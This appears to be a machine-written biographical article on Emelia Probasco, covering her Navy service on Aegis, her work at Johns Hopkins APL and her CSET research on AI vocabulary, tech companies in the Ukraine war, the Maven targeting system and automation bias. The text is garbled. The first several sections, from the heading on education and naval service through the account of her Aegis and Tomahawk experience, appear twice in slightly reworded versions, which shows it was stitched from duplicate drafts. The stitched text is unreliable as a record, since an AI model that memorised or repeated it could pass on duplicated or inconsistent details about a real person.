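# Emelia Probasco: her career from the US Navy to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

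## Education, naval service and the Applied Physics Laboratory, to 2022

Emelia Probasco, known as Emmy, is an American researcher who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence. She previously served in the US Navy as a surface warfare officer, an officer qualified to help run surface ships, including in combat. Since 2022 she has published mainly through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), first as a senior fellow and now as a non-resident senior fellow. CSET is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. According to its 2026 job notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, it provides decision-makers with data-driven analysis of how new technologies affect security.

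Reporters often quote her. Her CSET staff page, *Emelia Probasco*, lists appearances in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and the BBC, among others. Such a list is a weak measure of influence, but it shows that editors with quite different politics consider her worth consulting. Her background is probably part of the reason, since she has operated a largely automated weapon system and written speeches for the Navy's top admiral. In remarks to a meeting of Nobel laureates, diplomats and religious leaders, which CSET published in July 2026, she said she hoped to use her experience to connect such debates with the choices engineers make and the daily work of people in uniform.

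### Annapolis and Oxford

Probasco graduated in 2002 from the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, the four-year college that trains officers for the Navy and the Marine Corps. Her political science degree was a Bachelor of Science because the Academy requires all students to take core courses in mathematics, science and engineering, whatever their major.

She then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, which few Academy graduates receive. The U.S. Naval Academy's *USNA Honorable Graduates* lists 45 Rhodes Scholars from 1928 to 2008, and she is the only one for 2002, under the name Emelia M. Spencer.

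At Oxford she belonged to Wolfson College and took two master's degrees, one in economic and social history and the other in forced migration, the study of people forced from their homes by war, persecution or disaster. So all three of her degrees are in the social sciences or history, and she learned what she knows about radars and missiles at the Academy and in the Navy.

### Three years on the USS John Paul Jones

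The fullest account of her sea service is *Emelia Probasco*, a profile from her time as a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She spent three years aboard the USS John Paul Jones, a guided missile destroyer, and made two deployments to the Western Pacific, which later biographies call the Indo-Pacific. Her exact dates aboard are not on record, but they probably fall between 2004, when she would have finished two years at Oxford, and October 2007, by which time she was working in the Pentagon.

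In those three years she held four posts. As communications officer she would have looked after the ship's radios, satellite links and message traffic. Public affairs officer is usually a side duty on a destroyer, given to a junior officer with another main job, who deals with reporters and visitors and puts out news of the ship. An assistant operations officer helps plan where the ship goes and what it does there. Junior officers normally move between jobs like this. Her last post, fire control officer, bears directly on what she has written since.

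"Fire control" means aiming and guiding weapons. The main system for this on the ship was Aegis, which links radar, computers and missiles to track and shoot down aircraft and other missiles. The US Navy's fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System*, describes a centralised, automated system covering everything "from detection to kill". Its radar can track more than 100 targets. The radar is a phased array, a flat panel of many small elements that steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it can search the sky, follow targets it has already found and guide missiles at the same time.

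NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships, divides the process into four steps:

1. The radar sends out radio energy and picks up an approaching threat, even one flying faster than sound.
2. Computers merge the data from several sensors into one track, so that a single incoming missile shows up as a single object.
3. Operators choose a weapon, and the weapon control system calculates when to fire and where the interceptor should meet its target.
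4. The ship fires, and a fire control radar helps guide the missile in.

The whole sequence can take seconds, and it has to be that fast because a missile at twice the speed of sound covers about 40 kilometres in a minute. Nobody can do the geometry by hand in that time, so the machine does it. The crew decide whether the object on the screen is an enemy and whether to shoot, which are questions a machine is worse at answering.

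As fire control officer, Probasco was responsible for operating and maintaining this system. That job requires knowing whether the radar is working, whether the technicians can repair it at sea, and whether the people at the consoles have had enough practice. The authority to fire belongs to the captain, who can delegate it to the officer on watch. She was also the ship's expert on ballistic missile defence, which is harder than defending against aircraft. A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket, coasts along a high arc and comes down much faster than any aircraft, so the crew have to work out early where it is going.

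In the 2026 remarks, Probasco said that she had trained on and operated both Aegis and the Tomahawk, a long-range missile that steers itself to a target, and that these were then among the most autonomous weapons the American military had. "I was 26," she added. The CNAS profile does not mention the Tomahawk, so that part of her account rests on her word, but destroyers like hers carry both systems and I see no reason to doubt her.

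## Education, naval service and the Applied Physics Laboratory, to 2022

Emelia Probasco, known as Emmy, is an American researcher who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence. She came to the subject from the US Navy, where she was a surface warfare officer, qualified to help run surface ships and fight with them. Since 2022 she has published mainly through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), first as a senior fellow and now as a non-resident senior fellow. CSET is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. According to its 2026 job notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, CSET gives decision-makers data-based analysis of what new technologies mean for security.

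Reporters often quote her. Her staff page, CSET's *Emelia Probasco*, lists The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and the BBC among the outlets that have featured her work. An employer's list of press mentions is a weak measure of influence, but it does show that editors with quite different politics value her comments. This is probably due in part to her background, since she has operated a largely automated weapon system and written speeches for the Navy's top admiral. In July 2026, she told a meeting of Nobel laureates, diplomats and religious leaders, in remarks that CSET published, that she hoped to use her experience to connect such debates with the choices engineers make and the daily work of people in uniform.

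### Annapolis and Oxford

Probasco graduated in 2002 from the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, the four-year college that trains officers for the Navy and the Marine Corps. Her political science degree was a Bachelor of Science because the Academy requires every student to take core courses in mathematics, science and engineering.

She then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, which provides two years of study and is awarded for academic record and character. Few Academy graduates receive one. The U.S. Naval Academy's *USNA Honorable Graduates* lists 45 Rhodes Scholars from 1928 to 2008, and she is the only one for 2002, under the name Emelia M. Spencer.

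At Oxford she belonged to Wolfson College and took two master's degrees, one in forced migration and one in economic and social history. None of her three degrees is in engineering or computing, so her technical grounding came from the Academy's core courses and the Navy.

### Three years on the USS John Paul Jones

The fullest account of her sea service is *Emelia Probasco*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, from her time as a fellow there. She spent three years aboard the USS John Paul Jones, a guided missile destroyer, and made two deployments to the Western Pacific. Her exact dates aboard are not on record, but they probably fall between 2004, when she would have finished two years at Oxford, and October 2007, by which time she was working at the Pentagon.

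She held four posts in those three years. As communications officer, she looked after the ship's radios, satellite links and message traffic. Public affairs officer is usually a junior officer's side duty on a destroyer, and involves dealing with reporters and visitors and putting out news of the ship. An assistant operations officer helps plan where the ship goes and what it does there. Junior officers normally move between jobs like this, but her last post, fire control officer, bears directly on what she has written since.

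"Fire control" means aiming and guiding weapons. The main system for this on the ship was Aegis, which links radar, computers and missiles to track and shoot down aircraft and other missiles. The U.S. Navy's fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System*, describes a centralised, automated system covering everything "from detection to kill". Its radar can track more than 100 targets. The radar is a phased array, a flat panel of many small elements that steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it can search the sky, track targets and guide missiles at the same time.

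NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships, divides the process into four steps:

1. The radar sends out radio energy and picks up an approaching threat, even one flying faster than sound.
2. Computers merge the data from several sensors into one track, so that a single incoming missile shows up as a single object.
3. Operators choose a weapon, and the weapon control system calculates when to fire and where the interceptor should meet its target.
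4. The ship fires, and a fire control radar helps guide the missile in.

The whole sequence can take seconds, and it has to be that fast because a missile at twice the speed of sound covers about 40 kilometres in a minute. Nobody can do the geometry by hand in that time, so the machine does it. The crew judges whether the object on the screen is an enemy and whether to shoot.

As fire control officer, Probasco was responsible for operating and maintaining this system. The job requires knowing whether the radar works, whether the technicians can repair it at sea if it doesn't, and whether the people at the consoles have had enough practice. The captain decides whether to shoot, but can delegate that decision to a senior officer on watch. Probasco was also the ship's expert on ballistic missile defence, a harder version of the same problem. A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket, coasts along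 a high arc and comes down much faster than any aircraft, so the crew have to work out early where it is going.

In the 2026 remarks, she said that she had trained on and operated both Aegis and the Tomahawk, a long-range missile that steers itself to a target, and that these were then among the most autonomous weapons the American military had. "I was 26," she added. The CNAS profile does not mention the Tomahawk, so that part of her account rests on her word, but destroyers like hers carry both, and it would be ordinary for one of their officers to have operated them. If she left the Academy at the usual age of about 22, she was 26 in about 2006, which fits with fire control being her last job aboard.

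Aegis as Probasco knew it was an older kind of automation that ran on rules engineers had written in advance, whereas most current AI learns its behaviour from data. Operators of both are in much the same position, because a fast machine gives them an answer and they have very little time to doubt it. She returned to Aegis as a researcher in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which compares the Navy's use of it with the Army's use of Patriot missiles.

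### The admiral's speechwriter

In October 2007 Probasco became special assistant and sole speechwriter to Admiral Gary Roughead, the Chief of Naval Operations. She was a lieutenant, the third-lowest officer rank. The Chief of Naval Operations is the Navy's most senior officer and advises the president and the defence secretary as one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He is responsible for the Navy's people, training and equipment but, despite the title, does not direct ships in battle.

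As Roughead's only speechwriter, Probasco had to write for all the audiences a chief of the Navy addresses, including sailors, Congress, shipbuilders and the heads of foreign navies, even on subjects she knew less about. She was three years out of graduate school and had spent most of that time at sea, so the job must have taught her quickly how the whole service worked and what its leaders argued over. The speeches are not a guide to her own opinions, including her later views on AI, because an admiral is responsible for what he says, whoever drafts it.

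She held the job for about two and a half years, which puts her departure in the spring of 2010. While she was in it, CNAS selected her as a Next Generation National Security Fellow for 2009–2010. The profile lists her as Roughead's special assistant, so she evidently did the fellowship alongside her Pentagon work.

After the Pentagon, she returned to Annapolis to teach political science at the Naval Academy. Her interests included defence policy and civil-military relations. Her start date is uncertain but cannot be much earlier than spring 2010. In April 2012 she was still a lieutenant and was faculty director of the Naval Academy Foreign Affairs Conference. This three-day event, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's *The Naval Academy Foreign Affairs Conference*, brings together more than 150 undergraduates from the United States and over a dozen other countries to discuss foreign policy.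 It is unclear when she stopped teaching or when she left the Navy.

### The Applied Physics Laboratory

Her next known employer was the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, a non-profit division of Johns Hopkins University that works for the government. It has more than 8,000 staff doing research and development for the Defense Department, NASA, the intelligence agencies and others, according to the Defense Science Board's *James Miller*, a biography of one of APL's senior officials. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emelia Probasco* describes APL as the country's largest University Affiliated Research Center. The Pentagon uses that label for university laboratories with which it maintains long-term relationships to keep certain engineering skills available. APL's work ranges from the deep sea to space, and Johns Hopkins APL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025)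 emphasizes building prototypes that can quickly be put to use.

Her first identifiable post at the laboratory was as special assistant to Christine Fox, its assistant director for policy and analysis. Fox knew well how the Pentagon decides what to buy. She had been president of the Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy's federally funded research centre, and from 2009 she directed Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the Pentagon office that checks whether programmes are worth what they cost. She then served for five months as acting deputy secretary of defense, at that time the highest post a woman had held in the department.

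According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Christine Fox Returns to Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab as Assistant Director*, Fox's new office was meant to get the laboratory more involved in national issues and help it contribute to policy on security and space, building on its existing strategic studies group. It is hard to say how much of this Probasco did, since the title "special assistant" can cover many kinds of work.

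Fox took up the post in May 2014, so Probasco cannot have worked for her in that role before then, though she may have joined the laboratory earlier in another role. The exact date is uncertain, but she arrived after teaching in the spring of 2012 and before the spring of 2017.

In May 2017 Johns Hopkins APL named her its chief communications officer, to lead communications across the organisation and oversee its Office of Communications and Public Affairs. According to the announcement, she had spent more than ten years leading "operational, engineering, analysis and communication efforts" in the Navy and at the laboratory. This generous description does not separate her work for the two employers, and the engineering could easily be the Aegis work on the John Paul Jones.

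Her role grew when the laboratory set up a Communications Department in 2020. Both CSET and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences list her as department head and chief communications officer. She was responsible for the laboratory's own messages and for technical communication, which at a place like APL means explaining to sponsors and the public what the engineers have made and why it matters.

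Probasco's known jobs at APL were on the policy staff and as head of communications, not in laboratory research. Neither APL nor CSET credits her with a technical project of her own there. She had run missile systems as a naval officer, and at APL she spent some years explaining technology that other people had built.

By 2017 she was on the board of the Association of American Rhodes Scholars, where she had served since at least 2012, and she later became its vice president. She was also a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a fixed-length membership for younger professionals, and is now a life member.

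In October 2022 Johns Hopkins APL gave both of Probasco's titles to Ann Kedia, who had been the Communications Department's managing executive since the department began. The announcement does not include the date Probasco left. CSET was calling Probasco a senior fellow that month, when Foreign Affairs published an article she had co-written on technology companies and the war in Ukraine, so she had moved to Georgetown by then.

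## First research at CSET: the language of trustworthy AI and technology companies in Ukraine, 2022 to 2024

Probasco probably joined CSET as a senior fellow at least a few weeks before October 2022. The oldest item on her CSET staff page is a policy paper that compares two successive government drafts, the later one from 18 August 2022. The paper also includes thanks to thirteen people for their comments.

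Over the next two years she worked mainly on the vocabulary of trustworthy AI and the role of American technology companies in Ukraine. Both subjects concern the Pentagon's dealings with people outside its command.

### What "reliable" means

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. By 2022 it wanted standard definitions to go with them. In CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), Probasco proposed that the Pentagon adopt most of the terms in a guide to managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already drafting, rather than write its own from scratch. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that leads on American technical standards, was drafting the guide with advice from companies, academics and foreign governments.

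She expected three benefits. People building AI in the Pentagon, elsewhere in government and in industry would misunderstand each other less often. Each term would cover a single idea that an engineer could test. American officials would also use the same words when they negotiated abroad.

Her best example is "reliable." To NIST, reliability means that a system keeps performing as required over a set period and under set conditions. The Pentagon uses "reliable" to cover safety, security and effectiveness together. Suppose an algorithm that recognises mobile missile carriers in images is right 99.99 percent of the time. If its accuracy falls to 98 percent after some months in the field, it will miss 200 carriers in every 10,000 instead of one, perhaps because it mistakes them for passenger buses. NIST's definition addresses this kind of decline. Probasco is slightly harsh on the Pentagon,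 because its definition does require testing over a system's whole life, but it doesn't specify what the tests should check for.

She also wanted the Pentagon to add terms missing from its principles, including robustness. Many AI systems work well on the inputs their designers expected but badly on others, and an enemy will look for inputs that make them fail.

She would have kept only two of the Pentagon's own words, "responsible" and "traceable." "Responsible" reflects the military rule that commanders answer for their judgment. If a commander sends out an autonomous vehicle and its presence escalates a conflict, the commander is responsible even if the vehicle did nothing aggressive. "Traceable" includes a requirement that the relevant personnel understand the technology and how to operate it. The Pentagon can order people to learn such things, while NIST can only advise them to. Probasco,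 a former fire control officer, pointed out that somebody still had to decide who was qualified to use each system, and after what training.

### The Inigo Montoya problem

She next asked whether researchers use these words as policymakers do. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) is named after a swordsman in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that his employer understands a word he keeps using. Probasco and her co-authors chose 13 keywords, nearly all from NIST's guide, and searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021. They found 322,209 papers that used the keywords, or 14 percent of the total. For each keyword, they reviewed the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021, 650 in all.

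More than half of the "reliability" papers used the word in NIST's sense. About a third were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. The "safety" papers were split roughly evenly between NIST's sense and using AI to make something else safe. An official who counted papers on safe AI by keyword would therefore include papers on software that checks whether workers are wearing helmets.

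The meanings of "bias" differ more. Officials usually mean unfair discrimination, but nearly two-thirds of the abstracts used the word in a technical sense, for the assumptions that let an algorithm generalise from examples or for some of the numbers a neural network adjusts in training. The paper's opening summary gives an even split, which does not match the more detailed account inside. The sample is small, and the authors did not present it as representative.

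A month later, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) used a method that depends less on keywords. CSET groups scientific papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. Toney and Probasco looked for clusters where at least 25 percent of the papers contained one of the 13 keywords, and found 18. Six dealt with adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to fool an AI system. This method also finds relevant papers that use none of the keywords.

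They also counted how widely each word had spread. AI papers mentioning reliability appeared in 15,103 clusters, and those mentioning accountability in 608. Toney and Probasco say this is because almost every branch of AI uses reliability as a measure, while some of the rarer words belong to specialist fields. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later followed up the study in a series of posts. *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* reports that the 18 clusters contained about 30,000 articles from the previous five years.

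### Five allies, six words

Governments also disagree among themselves about what the terms used to describe trustworthy AI mean. Probasco and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, compared ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They marked up the texts by hand and found six terms common to all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The meaning of "explainability", for example, varied between the documents.

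| Country | Who should get an explanation | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Users, creators, legal representatives and the public | The result |
| Canada | People affected by the decision | That AI is involved, how it works, its training data and the result |
| Japan | Decided case by case | The result |
| United Kingdom | People affected, including children, as well as staff and auditors | That AI is involved, how it works and the result |
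| United States | Users and "others, as appropriate" | How it works and the result |

A company selling the same product in all five countries would have to prepare for the strictest reading of each column. One government might also want it to disclose data that another considered private or sensitive.

Probasco and Curlee's clearest example of real trouble was a 2016 dispute in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica accused the company Northpointe of selling courts a biased algorithm for bail and sentencing decisions. Some analysts thought the two sides meant different things by "fair". It could mean that a given risk score should be equally accurate for every race, or that mistakes should fall equally on every race. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no realistic algorithm can satisfy both definitions.

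They advised settling the easy points first, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and copying what had worked elsewhere. They liked Britain's detailed but voluntary guidance on explaining AI decisions, and Canada's practice of setting stricter requirements for systems whose effects are hard to reverse.

*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), the last paper in the series, combined the research and policy evidence for an academic conference. It concluded that the differences in meaning were real but small enough to bridge. The gap in attention was more worrying, because accountability is among the most frequent terms in the policy documents and the least frequent in the research. This is probably the most useful finding of the series, since agreeing on a definition would not by itself get anyone to do the missing research.

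The single vocabulary Probasco hoped for in 2022 does not yet exist. NIST finished its guide in January 2023, but left out an earlier table matching its terms to those of other governments. It also released a trial glossary that year, which lists the various meanings of each term without choosing between them. In December one of its officials, Elham Tabassi, was still calling a shared understanding of words like "bias" difficult but important, according to Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023). The Pentagon has kept its own approach somewhat separate. DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, as of January 2025, described that approach as "unique", although its aim of turning principles into concrete benchmarks for each use is close to what she had asked for.

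### Companies in the war in Ukraine

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk announced the same day that the service was on. By October, Ukraine's army depended on it. Musk had by then refused to activate it in Crimea, reportedly because he feared Russian escalation, and had repeatedly changed his mind about who should pay. ECFR's *Ukraine one year on* puts Starlink's spending by October at about $80 million, though it is unclear how much of this the company paid itself.

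Probasco and Christine Fox, her former boss at APL, told this story in *Big Tech Goes to War* (2022), a Foreign Affairs article. American companies have often worked in wars. Ford built bombers in the Second World War, and Kellogg Brown & Root built and staffed bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. But those companies had government contracts, so officials knew what they had bought. In Ukraine, many firms acted on their own initiative and often for free. Microsoft fought off cyberattacks, satellite companies such as Maxar supplied images, and a start-up called Primer analysed Russian commanders' unencrypted voice messages.

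Fox and Probasco admired this but thought it a poor basis for planning. The companies had mixed motives, including their leaders' convictions and hopes of government business and good publicity, and any of these could lead them to decide differently in the next war. The firms also risked Russian retaliation against their networks or their people. Fox and Probasco recommended that officials and executives start talking regularly, first at senior level, so that each side would know in advance what the other could and would do. They cited as models a US Space Command scheme with nine space companies and the groups in which companies already share warnings of cyberattacks.

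Later research supports their account of how the companies behaved. Schroeder's Atlantic Council report, *Building the digital front line* (2025), found that firms gave essential and often irreplaceable help, and that in the early months they did so largely without being asked. ORF Middle East's *Private Control of Connectivity in Modern Conflict* draws on the Atlantic Council's work and describes a similar mix of moral and reputational motives.

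### The Volunteer Force workshop

CSET then brought together some of the people involved, which led to a short report, *Volunteer Force* (Fox and Probasco, 2023). *Volunteer Force* lists 14 participants, including several from CSET and Primer's founder, Sean Gourley. The group was a roughly even mix of business leaders and former American officials, with one representative of the British defence ministry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

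They all agreed that companies could move much faster than governments. A chief executive can switch on a satellite service within hours. The participants from companies complained that officials too often treated them as "dirty contractors" who only wanted money, and that the Pentagon was bad at buying software, especially from firms new to working with it. One participant said that Ukraine was short of technology, whereas "the U.S. doesn't have a technology problem, it has an acquisition problem."

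They also explained why goodwill does not last. Companies have obligations to shareholders, customers and employees, and cannot compete for long with rivals that work for free. Some had needed help from diplomats and police to protect American staff whom Russia had targeted.

Taiwan worried them more. Russia's invasion was a plain breach of international law by a country where few of them did much business. China is a big market for many American technology companies, makes parts for their products and is home to many of their employees. "The cost is high and the imperative is unclear," as one participant put it. Before a crisis, the companies wanted:

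- a clear public case for helping Taiwan, with political agreement in Washington and among allies;
- sanctions and other laws that would make their choices simpler;
- contracts, which would protect their employees and cover their costs;
- people and equipment already in the region (one firm had opened an office in Taiwan).

Several also advised firms to decide on their own principles before a war. Fox and Probasco concluded that the government urgently needed to contract faster and talk more with industry. The group asked for a second workshop with serving officials, but noted that the law would make this hard to arrange.

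The workshop is good evidence of what executives were thinking, but weaker evidence for the remedies it proposed. Companies that sell to the Pentagon have an interest in faster contracts, and no serving American official was there to defend slower contracting.

### Drones from the shop

Probasco found some independent support for the complaint in November 2023, at a conference in Warsaw on drones in Ukraine. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which she was advising by 2025, hosted it with Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for defence technology. CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine* is her account of what the front-line operators, officials and manufacturers there, about 200 in all, told each other.

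The number of drone makers in Ukraine had grown from seven to about 200 in roughly a year, according to one participant. The companies sent new models straight to pilots at the front and changed them based on the pilots' feedback. Several people warned that a drone that had worked three months earlier might now be useless. American vendors, by contrast, described waiting almost six months for a contract and then filling the order within weeks.

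Speed also helps explain why Ukraine relied on DJI, a Chinese company whose drones are sold in ordinary electronics shops. Participants said that a contract with DJI took a few days, while one with a European maker took four or five months. One participant claimed that DJI was selling equally to Russia, which would make it awkward to depend on. Smaller firms could expose their intellectual property by testing a drone in battle.

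Probasco cautioned that these were stories, not proof. Nobody at the conference presented an assessment of how much the cheap drones were achieving, and one speaker blamed friendly fire for half of the early losses. Operators were unimpressed by AI, which one dismissed as "nonsense". These views date from late 2023 and are not a guide to the war now.

### Can a government rely on them?

The harshest criticism of relying on technology companies came from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2023), in *What Happens When Tech Bros Run National Security?*, an essay for Time. Musk had refused to provide Starlink for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's fleet, and the drones washed up on shore. Farrell and Newman called him "at best a highly unreliable ally" whom Washington still had to placate, because Ukrainian commanders could not talk to their troops without him. On this view, a private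 citizen could veto a military operation, and regular meetings with officials would not take that power away.

Probasco gave her fullest answer in April 2024. *In a Taiwan conflict, tough choices could come for Big Tech* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2024) argued that the government should depend less on "wartime charity". It recommended that the government be able to sign contracts during a crisis and pay for alternatives to SpaceX, including the Pentagon's own launch capability. It also recommended helping companies that were already moving some of their business out of China.

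Bresnick and Probasco noted that Microsoft, Apple and Google earned about 1 percent of their revenue in Russia. CSET's *Which Ties Will Bind* found that none of 18 American technology firms that helped Ukraine had significant economic links to Russia. Apple and Tesla, however, earned around 20 percent of their revenue in China, where Apple made 95 percent of its hardware and Tesla reportedly made more than half of its electric cars. Even so, Bresnick and Probasco opposed forcing companies to leave China, because it would be expensive and because cutting economic ties might reduce the economic damage a war would cause and so make war more likely.

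Their plan deals well with the problem of money, and a second supplier is the best protection against a veto like Musk's. But satellite networks take years to build, so some services may have no second supplier when a war starts. Contracts help only if companies will sign them, and a firm with factories in China has good reason to hesitate. Bresnick and Probasco accepted that executives would still face hard choices and urged them to think those choices through beforehand.

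The Pentagon had signed a contract with SpaceX for services in Ukraine by the time their article appeared. Dependence on the company remained a concern, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was still using Starlink to illustrate how fragile outsourced national security is. A contract also does not settle every dispute. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over how the military could use the company's models.

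## Research on AI in military decisions, 2024 to 2026

In June 2023, while she was still writing about vocabulary and Ukraine, Probasco began studying the 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army sends abroad at short notice. The corps already used AI to help choose targets, through the Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir. Maven is a decision support system, meaning it gathers and analyses information for commanders and their staff but leaves the decisions to them. Most of her research since then has been about such systems.

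### Scarlet Dragon

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its suppliers developed Maven. Probasco's team, which included Christine Fox and two others from APL, interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors over about eight months and watched one development exercise.

In April 2017 Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up a team called Project Maven to bring AI into military operations, and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, in charge. Cukor wanted to connect analysts more closely with the people who fire weapons. The Army first assigned him a military intelligence brigade. He found a better match in the 18th Airborne Corps, where General Erik Kurilla and an artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, shared his interest. Kurilla judged the project more by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets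 than by whether the software met its milestones.

The corps tied the software's development to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each cycle lasted 90 days and went roughly like this:

1. O'Callaghan set goals for the next version instead of a fixed list of requirements.
2. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed the other suppliers, brought in companies to meet them. Sometimes several companies competed on the same task.
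3. Soldiers tried the result in an exercise, while company engineers sat beside them, taught them to use it and noted what they found frustrating.
4. The companies improved their products or made way for others, and the next cycle began.

The exercises started with simple simulations and built up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that the first experiment, in August 2020, went poorly. One soldier said early on of the AI, "This s--- don't work." Later, soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell.

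Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part, and some people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. Several firms worked at a loss or before they had a contract. She took this as evidence against the "dirty contractor" label that executives had complained about at her Ukraine workshop. It is only partial evidence, because a company may accept a loss in the hope of a large contract later. Palantir began as a subcontractor, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

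### What the software changed

Without Maven, the corps' staff did most targeting by hand. They collected data from separate systems, asked for permission, matched weapons to targets and passed the orders on. They also lacked easy access to satellite images. The software changed nearly every step, though people still made the main judgments.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
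| Find | Combines satellite, drone and other data, and marks possible targets | Check the marked images |
| Choose | Shows targets and friendly forces on one map | Rule out unlawful targets and set priorities |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| Fire | Sends approved orders to artillery units | Carry out the strike |
| Assess | Stores reports of the damage | Judge whether the strike worked |

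### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known finding in *Building the Tech Coalition* is that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about 20 people in its cell, while the one in Iraq had the support of more than 2,000.

The comparison is hard to check. The corps shared data from Maven with the researchers, but Probasco gives no measurements or source and does not say which aspects of performance matched, possibly because the military was using the system and details were secret. The corps was also a formal partner in the study, along with CSET and APL, and had an interest in looking good. The date is uncertain too, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the result in 2022 and CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The later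 paper also states the finding more strongly, as 20 people doing what had "required" 2,000.

The 20 people appear not to include the company engineers who kept the software running. Some of the reduction in staff since the Iraq cell probably came from two decades of progress in networks and databases rather than from AI.

An exercise such as Scarlet Dragon can show that the software runs, that data reach the right people and that a small team can get through the steps quickly. The result is fair evidence about staffing and speed, but poor evidence about how often the same team would hit the wrong target in a war, because wrong choices in the exercise killed nobody and no real enemy was trying to deceive the sensors. The US military has since used Maven against Iran, a much harder test, but a count of targets struck does not show how many were the wrong ones.

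### When people trust the machine too much

In November 2024 Probasco, Lauren Kahn and Ronnie Kinoshita published a study of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against other evidence. This bias can lead people to do nothing because the machine gave no warning, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. The researchers trace the problem to three levels (the user, the design of the system and the organisation) and give a case for each.

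They use Tesla as their case study of the user. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. The car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software with more prominent warnings, but it did not require training, and drivers could ignore the instructions.

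For design, they compare Airbus, whose aircraft stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing, whose aircraft warn pilots but let them go ahead. Both approaches have good safety records. In 2009, however, ice caused an Air France Airbus to receive inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the plane and, amid many alerts, did not recognise the stall. Some investigators worried that so much protection had left pilots out of practice. The Boeing example is the 737 Max, whose crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the company added software it had not explained well to pilots. This example fits the definition less well, since pilots are unlikely to place too much trust in a system they barely know about.

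The third case compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the system Probasco had worked with as a fire control officer. It draws on published documents, not her own service. Patriot does much the same job as Aegis, and both can run at several levels of automation. At the lowest level, an operator identifies each object on the radar. At a higher level, the system picks out the threats and a person decides whether to fire. At the highest level, the system fires by itself unless someone stops it.

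The Army's 2002 guidance made fully automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. In 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The system was not always in automatic mode, and in some of the incidents a person made the final decision and still confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system.

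The Navy tended to rely on people. Several qualified sailors help identify aircraft on Aegis, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be faulty. Human involvement did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of an attack that weekend, reported a military aircraft descending.

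So neither approach is safe in itself. The comparison supports this well but cannot show which approach is safer, because it covers only a handful of accidents and leaves out the times each system was used without trouble. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained.

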